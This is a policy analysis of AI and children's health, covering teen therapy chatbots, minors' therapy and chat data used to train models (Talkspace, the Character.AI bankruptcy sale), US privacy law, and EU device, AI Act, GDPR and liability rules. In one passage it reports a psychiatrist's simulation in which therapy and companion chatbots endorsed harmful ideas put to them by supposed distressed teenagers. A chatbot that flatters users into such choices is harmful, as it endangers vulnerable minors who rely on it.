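The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding, discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. The main scenario was a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not seeing a therapist. Members thought it could widen access to care, but wanted good evidence of benefit, a reliable way to bring in a human during a crisis, and monitoring after sale. They were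 more cautious about children and adolescents, who may be more easily influenced or become dependent. Results from adults are also a poor guide to how a chatbot would affect them.

### What trials have found

The best evidence for a generative therapy chatbot comes from adults. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth College researchers, with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used the chatbot for four weeks, while the others were on a waiting list. Among users with depression, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%. Among those with anxiety, anxiety symptoms fell by an average of 31%. Both improvements were significantly larger than in the waiting-list group.

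People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The trial doesn't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist or an ordinary chatbot, or how well it works unsupervised. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses. That is about one intervention for every four users.

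Trials have included minors, but they provide little evidence. Nicol and colleagues (2022) tested a version of Woebot on fewer than 20 adolescents aged 13 to 17 with symptoms of depression. The study examined whether such a trial was feasible and whether teenagers would accept the app, and it was too small to show reliably that the app worked. Woebot also used responses that people had written in advance, so it could not generate a dangerous new answer as a language model can. No trial comparable to Therabot's seems to exist for minors.

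In a 2025 simulation, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as distressed teenagers and put harmful ideas, such as dropping out of school, to ten therapy and companion chatbots. They endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, and none of the ten opposed every idea. The chatbots have changed since then, and a psychiatrist may not write as a teenager would, but the simulation tested a basic part of a therapist's job, which is supporting a client while disagreeing with them.

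Even a low error rate matters over a long conversation. If a chatbot mishandled 1% of a distressed teenager's messages, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 messages would be 63%. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges, which would make errors more likely as a conversation goes on.

### Ban therapy chatbots or allow them?

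The strongest objection to a ban is that many teenagers have no therapist. According to a figure cited by McBain and colleagues, about 40% of American adolescents with major depression receive no mental health care. Cost, waiting lists and reluctance to tell their parents keep teenagers from getting care. If Illinois removes purpose-built apps, some of these teenagers will instead use general-purpose chatbots, which may have less clinical input.

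John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted by JURIST, opposes holding AI companies strictly liable. He argues that courts see the harm but not the wider benefits, so liability could discourage systems that do more good than harm. For example, a teenager who felt better after talking to a chatbot won't appear in a lawsuit. But some harms are equally hard to see, such as when a teenager puts off seeing a doctor for a year because the chatbot seems to be enough. Nobody has measured either effect well in minors, so it is unknown whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

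The case against permissive rules is that they leave nobody responsible for the treatment. A counsellor owes the girl a duty of care, can lose their licence, and can call for help if she is in danger. A company that promised only conversation can deny that it was treating her, and if she dies, her parents may spend years arguing about whether the software was legally a product. Utah's law partly addresses this by encouraging suppliers to involve therapists and plan for risks, but it does not require a trial in the age group that will use the software.

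Some companies now alert parents when a teenager's messages suggest serious danger. OpenAI introduced such alerts in September 2025 for families who link their accounts. They could save lives, but some teenagers confide in a chatbot because their parents are the problem. For that reason, Illinois lets a 15-year-old see a counsellor in confidence, and presumes that contacting parents would be detrimental if the counselling concerns abuse by them. An automated alert would need the same exception, or a trained person to decide whom to call.

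States could instead let teenagers use a therapy chatbot that had been tested in trials with people their age, if a named clinician supervised it, could intervene and was legally responsible. This is close to how researchers ran the Therabot trial. Illinois's Act would not allow it, because licensed professionals may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, even under supervision. The ban therefore covers the form of AI therapy with the best evidence, but may not cover the general-purpose chatbots that teenagers already use.

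## Children's health data used to build AI

Therapy by text message leaves a complete written record, which a company can use to train a chatbot. This matters for Teenspace and Character.AI, which teenagers have used for support. Teenspace connected young New Yorkers with licensed human therapists under a city contract. Character.AI's bankruptcy put users' conversations with its chatbots up for sale.

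### What Teenspace collected

In October 2023, New York City hired the online therapy company Talkspace to offer free therapy to residents aged 13 to 17. The service cost the city $26 million. The city's *About Talkspace*, a guide for parents, explains that teenagers entered a birth date and address, answered questions about themselves, and gave a parent's email address so that the parent could consent. More than 16,000 young people used the service in its first year.

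In September 2024, the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, the New York Civil Liberties Union and AI for Families complained to the mayor about Teenspace, an online counseling service for New York City students. They objected that the site asked teenagers very sensitive questions before they could create an account or read the privacy policy, and that the policy allowed data to be used for marketing (Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *Privacy concerns with NYC student use of Teenspace online counseling service* (2024)).

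The groups also audited the site on a phone and found 15 advertising trackers and 34 cookies, with data going to companies including Facebook, Google and Amazon. In a second letter, the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy (2024) and its partners reported that a privacy consultancy had counted 61 trackers and cookies, including some from TikTok and Snapchat. The city was suing several of these social media companies for harming teenagers' mental health.

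A tracker can send an advertiser a record that someone using a particular phone viewed a page about therapy for teenagers. That disclosure is serious, but it reveals far less than what the teenager later tells the therapist. The audits did not show that therapy messages reached advertisers, and the consultancy could not tell how well Talkspace protected data after sign-up.

The New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene (2024) replied that federal and state medical privacy laws protected the teenagers. It added that its contract overrode Talkspace's privacy policy and barred the company from using personal data for anything except the therapy service. It said school privacy laws did not apply because the health department, not the education department, had signed the contract. The groups objected that schools had promoted the service heavily.

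In December 2024, New York City told the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy and its partners that Talkspace had removed the advertising trackers from the Teenspace website. The groups tested again in January and still found 15 trackers on a Talkspace page offering therapy to teenagers (Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, 2025). The disagreement was partly about which pages counted, since a teenager who started from Talkspace's main website passed through tracked pages on the way to Teenspace. In March 2025, Talkspace updated its *NYC Teenspace Privacy Policy* (2025), which it says fully matches the amended city contract.

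### Whose records trained Tee?

In June 2026, Talkspace (2026) announced Tee, a language model for mental health conversations. Its chief executive, Jon Cohen, told TD Securities that the company had further trained existing language models on its own database. Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* quotes Cohen as saying the database held 140 million messages and 6.2 million assessments. According to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce article, Talkspace built Tee on about 450 million pieces of data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes. The article describes the data as anonymised and says users had consented to share it.

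That consent may give users little control over their data. Talkspace's general privacy policy allows the company to use chat, audio and video to "develop new products". Proof News found that Americans can ask the company to delete their data but, unlike Europeans, cannot opt out of particular uses.

It is not publicly known whether Talkspace trained Tee on minors' records. Its page *AI supports high-quality, human-first care* doesn't specify whose records the company used. A New York City spokesperson told Proof News that using Teenspace data for anything except the service "is prohibited", which seems to rule out training Tee on it. But Talkspace has also treated teenagers under contracts in Seattle and Baltimore County, and it is unclear whether New York's contract still protects a record once Talkspace has removed the identifying details. The city could ask for an audit of where the training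 records came from and how old the patients were.

### HIPAA when the patient is a minor

HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, covers health insurers, claims processors, providers who bill electronically, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. Talkspace treats patients and bills insurers, so the law applies to its therapy records.

Parents are normally a child's *personal representative*, so they can see the child's records and sign permissions for their use. The exceptions are when the minor lawfully consents to care alone, when a court or another authorised person consents, and when the parent agrees that the child and therapist can keep the sessions confidential. In these cases the minor controls the permissions, although state law can still determine whether the parent sees the record. For example, a 15-year-old in Illinois who starts counselling alone would decide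 whether to allow the use of those records in a commercial product.

*Psychotherapy notes* have extra protection, and a provider needs written authorisation for most uses of them. One exception allows their use in programmes that train students to counsel, but it doesn't cover training software. The definition covers only notes that a therapist keeps separate from the main record, so a stored log of text messages probably doesn't qualify. Proof News describes a court case in which an employer obtained a transcript of everything a former employee had typed to her Talkspace therapist.

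HIPAA has no specific rule on training AI, so the purpose of the training matters. Providers can use identifiable records without permission for *health care operations*, which include improving the quality of their own care. A children's hospital that trains a sepsis model for its own wards has a good argument that the training qualifies. A company that trains a chatbot to sell by subscription has a much weaker argument and would probably need each patient's authorisation. Researchers can also ask a review board to waive authorisation.

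Companies can avoid these questions by *de-identifying* the records. They can remove 18 types of identifier, including names, detailed addresses and exact dates, provided they do not know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA no longer applies to the de-identified records, and the company needs no permission from parent or child.

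De-identification is less reliable for conversations than for laboratory results. If a girl told her therapist about her part in the school play, her brother's arrest and her fear of her swimming coach, a classmate who read the transcript could recognise her even with the names removed.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI had more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to registered minors, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The data to be auctioned included private chats, IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Children had told the app's "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

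In November 2026, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for its platform. The buyer had existed for one day, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the buyer's financial backer confidential. The original offer was $10 million in cash plus the assumption of some liabilities. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the offer depended on a court order that would transfer users' chats without asking them for consent again.

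When a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data in a way that conflicts with its privacy policy, US law requires an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the judge. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for one in October, calling Character.AI's policy "ambiguous". When users asked the chatbot whether it would share their conversations, it answered, "Not without your explicit permission" (Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). An ombudsman took up the role in November.

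The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, arguing that state law barred the company from selling sensitive chats and any chats users wrote as minors. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, adds that the buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data. The states also asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

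On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promised that no under-18 users' accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. It also denied that this was a sale to a data broker, saying the buyer plans to keep the platform running. The sale still needs the judge's approval, and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

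The promise addresses much of the states' objection, but its wording leaves a gap. The states wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, but the company promised to exclude accounts of "under-18 users". Someone who confided in a chatbot at 15 in 2023 may now be 18. If the company uses people's current ages, those chats could go to the buyer. The chats of a child who gave a false birth date could also go to the buyer.

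The sale also includes the AI models. Character.AI acknowledges training its models on users' interactions, and Jones points out that deleting the chats would not prove that their effect on the models was gone. The buyer might therefore own models trained on minors' chats even if it received none of the chats themselves.

### Why a fifteen-year-old can fall between the laws

HIPAA does not protect these chats, because calling a character "Therapist" does not make the company a health care provider. The main federal law on children's online data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), requires commercial services to obtain a parent's verifiable consent if they are directed at children under 13 or know they are collecting data from a child that young. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI failed to obtain this consent and then used children's emotional disclosures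 to improve its model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosing data to train or develop AI is not integral. Companies also need a written retention policy and cannot keep children's data indefinitely.

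The separate-consent rule gives less protection when a company trains its own model, because that may involve no disclosure to a third party. The company must still tell parents how it uses the data, get their general consent and follow the limits on how long it can keep the data. These protections don't apply to a child who first uses the service at 13 or older.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers many companies that HIPAA does not. It protects information linked to the physical or mental health of people of any age. A company needs consent to use this information for anything not necessary to provide the service the person requested, so it would probably need consent to train a model for a new product. Users can demand that a company delete their information, and families can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

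| Conversation | HIPAA | COPPA | Washington's Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 15-year-old and a Talkspace therapist | Applies | Does not apply | Exempts HIPAA-protected records |
| A 15-year-old and a Character.AI character | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies to health information if the user is in Washington |
| An 11-year-old and a Character.AI character | Does not apply | Applies if the company knows the user's age or aims the service at children | Applies to health information if the user is in Washington |

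Washington's Act normally requires a signed authorisation before a company sells health data, but not when a buyer takes over the company's assets, including in bankruptcy. The buyer must then follow the Act. The Act therefore might not stop the Character.AI sale, but it would give users in Washington rights against the new owner. It doesn't settle whether a 15-year-old or a parent should consent, and it doesn't expressly require a company to delete a model trained on data that has since been deleted.

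The FTC can require a company that has broken the law to destroy models built with users' data. In 2022, it made WW International and its Kurbo weight-loss service destroy models built with data from children under 13. It had earlier ordered the photo app Everalbum to destroy models built with users' biometric data. The states cited such orders in the Character.AI case. The FTC can also act against deceptive promises to users of any age, so it could help a 15-year-old if a company broke a promise of confidentiality. But this protection depends on what the company promised, and a company that openly reserves the right to train on chats is harder to challenge.

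### When the child grows up and objects

Suppose a mother lets a hospital use her nine-year-old son's records to develop AI, and he objects at 19. The hospital can delete his file, but it cannot simply remove the file's effect on a model already trained on it. The records of thousands of patients each slightly changed the same set of numbers during training, so the model does not store his as a separate entry.

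The surest way to remove a patient's data from a model is to retrain it from the beginning without that data, which can be expensive. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed dividing the data into parts and training a smaller model on each. With 20 equal parts, removing one patient means retraining only one model. But if 20 randomly chosen patients object, about 13 models will need retraining on average. The method is also awkward for rare childhood diseases, because dividing a small dataset leaves each model with too few cases.

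If the hospital de-identifies the boy's record by destroying every link to him, it also cannot find the record when he asks for its removal. Keeping a coded link, stored separately under strict control, makes withdrawal possible but leaves some risk that someone will identify him.

US law gives young adults little control over health data collected in their childhood. A HIPAA authorisation signed by a parent normally remains valid after the child turns 18, until it expires or the new adult revokes it. Revoking it does not undo what a hospital has already done in reliance on it. Federal research rules are stricter. If a study is still using identifiable data when a child reaches adulthood, the researchers generally need the new adult's own consent, unless an ethics board waives it. These rules do not apply to properly de-identified records.

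ACCEPT-AI, published in 2023 by Muralidharan, Burgart and colleagues, is a set of recommendations for using children's data in AI research. The name stands for age, communication, consent and assent, equity, protection of data, and technology. It recommends that researchers consider the children's ages and development, explain the project in terms families can understand, and seek the child's assent as well as the parent's permission. Researchers should also examine who is missing from the data and how the technology could expose or disadvantage children. The recommendations are voluntary, and a child's assent at nine does not reliably predict what that person will want at 19.

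Asking people for consent again when they reach adulthood would respect their later judgement. The debate over whether to do this began in medical research, especially research using collections of stored tissue and data. Brothers and Wilfond (2018) argued in *Pediatrics* that seeking consent at the age of majority was preferable but not obligatory. Richter and colleagues found that consent procedures for children are still undeveloped in medical AI.

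The number of childhood records a hospital could use to build AI would depend heavily on how it treated people who didn't reply to a request for consent. For example, it might write to 1,000 former patients on their eighteenth birthdays and get 500 replies, 50 of them refusals. It could then use 450 records if it required a "yes", or 950 if it removed only the people who said "no". Requiring a "yes" could also bias the data, because people who had moved often or had unstable housing would be less likely to get the letter. Under the looser rule, the hospital would count them as willing even if the letter never reached them.

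A reasonable compromise would be to treat silence as agreement for a hospital's diagnostic model, if the records are well protected, but to require explicit agreement for therapy conversations and commercial products. The hospital should ask before training the next version, when leaving someone out is easy. It should also tell parents at the start that an existing model might keep what it learned from their child's data.

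### The cost of leaving children out

The strongest reason to use children's data is that models trained on adults can fail in children, as the chest X-ray experiment showed. Strict consent rules could worsen the shortage of paediatric data. The children who lost out would mostly be future patients, who have no say in whether today's families or hospitals withhold records.

Talkspace's suicide alert, which scans messages for signs of risk and warns the therapist, is an example of this conflict. In a 2021 study that Talkspace cites, a version of the alert ranked a suicidal sentence above an ordinary one about 83% of the time. Teenagers may express despair in slang or jokes that seldom appear in adults' messages, so training on teenagers' messages could make the alert safer for them. If read strictly, a contract like New York's might prevent such training, because improving the software for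 future patients is not part of treating current ones.

The need for children's data does not justify every use of it. There is a much stronger case for using teenagers' messages to build an alert that helps therapists protect them than to build a companion chatbot that earns money by keeping them talking. The need for data also doesn't justify a company deciding alone, without telling families or letting them refuse.

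Developers can also learn a lot from children's data without training on it. Records used only to test a finished model do not change the model, so the developer can remove a patient from the next test without retraining. With 200 affected children in the test, a measured sensitivity of 90% would be accurate to within about four percentage points. Testing won't repair a model that performs badly in children, but a hospital would know from the results not to use it on them.

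## A child treated in the European Union

Four EU laws affect a child whose hospital uses AI. The software must comply with medical device law before the hospital can buy it, and the AI Act will add duties for the developer and the hospital. Data protection law covers the use of the child's records. Product liability law applies only after an injury. Each country sets its own rules on consent to treatment, and patients can consent alone from 16 in the Netherlands and from 15 in Denmark.

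Suppose that in March 2027 a German hospital admits an eight-year-old boy with a serious kidney infection. His parents consent for him. The hospital's software is a model trained mostly on adults' records but labelled for patients aged two and over. It recommends the antibiotic gentamicin.

The boy is 125 centimetres tall, and his blood contains 0.9 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. That level is normal for a man but high for a small boy, who has much less muscle to produce it. A standard adult formula puts his kidney function at about 135 millilitres a minute (adjusted for body size), but a children's formula puts it at about 57. The software uses the adult estimate and recommends a full dose every day. His doctor follows the advice, the drug builds up in his body, and he permanently loses much of his hearing.

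| Law | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Medical Device Regulation | In force, though companies can sell some older software under earlier rules until the end of 2028 |
| AI Act's duties for high-risk medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force |
| New Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

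### Device law before the hospital buys

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, contains the European Union's device rules. Its Rule 11 normally puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa. The software is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

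Under official guidance, the boy's software would probably be in Class IIb. A literal reading of the rule would put it in Class III, because deafness is irreversible. But almost any treatment decision can cause irreversible harm, so the guidance also considers how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software determines the treatment.

Software in any of these three classes needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent testing organisation approved by a national authority. Its auditors inspect how the company manages risks, software changes and complaints, and they return at least once a year. They also examine the technical evidence for every Class III device, but in Class IIb they can examine just a sample from each group of similar devices. The program's class therefore affects whether anyone outside the company reviews its evidence.

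A reviewer who does examine the software should ask how many children the company tested it on. The regulation requires the instructions to specify the intended patients "as appropriate", and the clinical evidence must support use in those patients. These requirements are stricter than the American labelling rules, but they set no minimum number of children and do not require results by age.

A hospital that builds its own software can avoid assessment by a notified body under certain conditions. It must, for example, justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A children's hospital can often do so because few products are designed for children.

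The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December 2025, is meant to simplify the medical device rules. It would move some decision software to Class I, which needs no notified body. The European Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament still has to agree a final text with the Council, which represents the member states.

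### What the AI Act will require

The AI Act treats AI software as high-risk if it is a medical device and must be assessed by a notified body. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only the narrow category of devices that companies can certify themselves may fall outside this definition. A program that moved to Class I would therefore probably lose both that outside assessment and its high-risk status.

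Article 9(9) requires the developer of a high-risk system to consider whether, given its purpose, it is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18. A developer who took this seriously would probably have discovered the creatinine problem, because any children's kidney specialist could have pointed it out. But the duty is only to consider the question. Other articles require training data that suit the people the system is meant to be used on, and instructions that give its performance for specific groups "when appropriate", but nothing expressly requires a separate error rate for eight-year-olds.

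Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that the person overseeing it can:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and notice when it is behaving oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

A screen that showed the boy's creatinine result next to the normal range for his age would help his doctor with the first and third of these much more than an override button would. The evidence from doctors who followed bad advice gives little reason to think a warning about automation bias would be enough.

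Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the system's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use. The article sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation and leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff. Hospitals must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but that minimum is far too short for a child's legal claim, which may be brought years after treatment.

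The boy's parents would not necessarily learn that the hospital had used AI. The Act's duty to inform people about a high-risk system, and their right to an explanation, apply to a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage of patients but not treatment recommendations in general. If the hospital had used AI to decide how urgently the boy needed to be seen, it would have had to tell the family once those rules applied.

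#### The postponement

None of these high-risk duties will apply in March 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Those for the separate list of sensitive uses start on 2 December 2027. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

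The duty that already applies is much weaker. Hospitals and developers must support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the people it will be used on. The omnibus softened this duty, so they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

For some systems, the delay could last beyond the new date. A developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before 2 August 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The boy's hospital could therefore still be using an exempt system in 2029. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, a category that might include some public hospitals.

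Existing notified bodies for medical devices can, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. When that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin, any body without a separate designation under the AI Act would have to stop these assessments.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time.

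#### Should the Act apply to medical devices at all?

The Act lists product laws in two groups. Its high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A, including medical devices. Almost none of those duties apply to products covered by Section B, and lawmakers are supposed to write similar requirements into those products' own laws instead.

Device manufacturers want to be in Section B. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, uses the example of an AI glucose monitor in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* to argue that the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device, so a second approval process for the AI would duplicate work already done under device law. The campaign group Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that under Section B, AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties attached to it, and that copying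 the requirements into device law would not make up for the loss.

Parliament wanted to move medical devices to Section B during the omnibus negotiations, but the Council's position "ultimately prevailed", according to MedTech Europe, and they stayed in Section A. As a compromise, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's duties can be limited because device law already gives equal protection.

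The dispute continues because the Commission's device reform would also move medical devices to Section B. CPME, which represents European doctors, prefers more guidance "without changing current frameworks" (CPME, 2026). The TÜV-Verband, whose members are German testing organisations that earn money from independent tests, warned after the health committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such tests could create new risks for patients.

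The manufacturers have a good argument that a company shouldn't have to prove the same thing twice in testing, since money spent on duplicate paperwork can't fund a study in children. But the argument doesn't apply to the hospital's duties, because device law mainly regulates companies. The omnibus did move machinery to Section B, and the Commission must write the Act's design requirements, including Articles 9 and 14, into machinery law. The list of provisions to copy does not include Article 26. If devices followed the same model, the developer would still have to consider under-18s, but the hospital could lose its specific duty to assign a competent overseer.

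### When the software uses the boy's records

The GDPR gives health data special protection, but it doesn't require a hospital to get the parents' consent to use the boy's records for his treatment. The hospital can rely on an exception for medical care by staff bound to secrecy. German medical law separately governs consent to gentamicin.

Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, laws that authorise such decisions and explicit consent. When the decision uses health data, as it almost always does in a hospital, it needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Recital 71, part of the law's introductory text, adds that such a measure "should not concern a child".

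This may affect the boy even though a doctor signed the order, because of a court ruling on credit scores. A German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. In that case a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that the woman would otherwise have no effective protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

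A clinician who approves nearly every recommendation looks rather like the bank. If the hospital's log showed that doctors accepted 99 of 100 recommended doses, the boy's parents could argue that the software had in effect decided his treatment. The hospital would answer that its doctors examine patients, order further tests and have a professional duty to disagree. A court would probably need to know more than the percentage, such as how long reviews took and what doctors did in difficult cases.

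If the parents won that argument, the hospital would need their explicit consent or a suitable law to support the decision. The parents would also have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that this right requires an understandable explanation of how the system used the person's data, and that a company cannot refuse simply by citing trade secrets. GDPR could give the family an explanation that the AI Act does not.

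The recital's sentence about children fits medicine badly because it would count against treatments such as automated insulin pumps, although children do better with them. But recitals are not binding, and European data protection authorities have accepted that automated decisions about children may sometimes be necessary, for example to protect their welfare. The parents' explicit consent is probably the safest basis for using a pump. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed.

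Since July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed developers and hospitals to use health data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the health data afterwards. Data protection law therefore need not stop a hospital from comparing the software's dosing errors in children and adults, but Article 4a doesn't require the hospital to make that comparison.

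### What the family would have to prove

The boy's parents could bring a product claim against the developer and a negligence claim against the hospital. The product claim falls under the 1985 Product Liability Directive if the developer supplied the software before 9 December 2026, and under the 2024 directive that replaces it if the developer supplied the software later.

| What the family needs | Old directive | New directive |
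| --- | --- | --- |
| To show that software is a product | Disputed for stand-alone software | Software is expressly a product |
| Evidence from the developer | Depends mainly on national court rules | A court can order disclosure once the claim is plausible |
| To show a defect | The family must prove it | The family must prove it, but a court presumes it in some cases |
| To show that the defect caused the injury | The family must prove it | The same, with presumptions |
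| Someone to sue | The manufacturer or importer, or a supplier who doesn't identify them | Also, in some cases, an authorised representative, a fulfilment company or whoever substantially modified the product |

Under the old directive, the developer could argue that a dose recommendation is just information, citing a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper that printed dangerous advice on applying grated horseradish to the skin. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive still excludes pure information, but its introductory text names AI systems as an example of software. The boy's family would argue that the defect was in how the program calculated the dose, not in text it contained.

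Under the new rules, the family would first present facts that make the claim plausible. The boy's blood test, the recommended dose, his hearing test and a specialist's opinion should be enough. The court could then order the developer to disclose the ages of the patients in its data, its test results and any complaints about children, while protecting trade secrets. Device law already requires an authority that suspects a device caused harm to help injured patients get information from the manufacturer.

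A court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The boy's family might prove such a breach by showing that the company violated device law by labelling the software for two-year-olds without adequate evidence from children. They could not rely on Article 9(9) of the AI Act, because it has been postponed and would not yet apply in March 2027.

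Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect. Hearing loss is a well-known effect of too much gentamicin. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the family shows that whatever is presumed is likely.

The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. It might show that the boy carries a genetic variant that makes even normal doses of gentamicin dangerous to hearing. It could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, a defence that some countries restrict. That defence would fail here, because the fact that children have lower creatinine is already in textbooks.

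The developer could not reduce what it owes the boy by blaming the doctor, although it could seek a contribution from the hospital. A parent's mistake would not reduce the amount either, unlike in some American states. The boy's right to sue under the directive normally ends ten years after the company placed the product on the market, or 25 years only if the injury was slow to appear. A baby's claim could expire before the child is old enough to make it, so the parents need to act.

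It is not entirely clear how the dates apply to software that a company updates every month. Software can count as a new product after a substantial modification, but probably not after a small correction. Each country had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, the family generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

### Negligence and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

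These product rules normally don't cover the hospital, because it provides a service. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2011 in a case about Thomas Dutrueux, a 13-year-old French boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery. But it allowed France to hold the public hospital liable without fault, as long as the hospital could recover the money from the manufacturer. An AI recommendation might not count as equipment the way a mattress does.

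In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped families with negligence claims. Courts could have ordered developers and hospitals to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a hospital had failed to follow the system's instructions or monitor the system, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, a link between that failure and the AI's output. The family would still have had to prove that the output caused the injury.

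The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Opponents had argued that the proposal overlapped with the new product liability rules and came before anyone knew how the AI Act would work. Those objections are fair with respect to developers, but the withdrawal leaves hospitals' liability to national law.

In Germany, the boy's family would argue that a competent doctor should have recognised the high creatinine and measured the level of gentamicin in his blood before continuing. If the court considered the failure to do so a gross error, it would presume that the error caused his hearing loss. German law also presumes a mistake when harm comes from a risk that the hospital could fully control, such as faulty equipment. Whether an AI recommendation is such a risk is unsettled. In France, a public fund can compensate serious medical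 accidents even if nobody was at fault, so a child with the same injury from the same software could have quite a different claim there.

### How much of this law is about children?

The provisions that would decide the boy's case hardly mention children, apart from Article 9(9) and one sentence in a recital. In *Artificial intelligence in pediatrics*, Kurath-Koller (2025), a children's heart specialist in Graz, criticises the AI Act for having no provisions specific to paediatrics. Kurath-Koller wants regulators to settle the minimum age for including a child's data, how consent should change as the child grows, and who controls predictive models that follow a person for decades.

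The usual reply to such criticism is that general duties already cover children. A company that labels software for use in two-year-olds must have evidence for that age group, and the new liability rules make mistakes expensive. Detailed rules could also go out of date quickly or suit some children badly.

This reply works reasonably well for the boy because his software's label included him, but much less well if the label is for adults only. The developer then has little reason to study children, though hospitals may use the software on them anyway. EU drug law deals with a similar problem more directly, through rules that have no equivalent for devices. Since 2007 it has generally required companies to plan studies in children for new medicines unless they get a waiver or deferral, and has rewarded completed studies with extra protection from competition.

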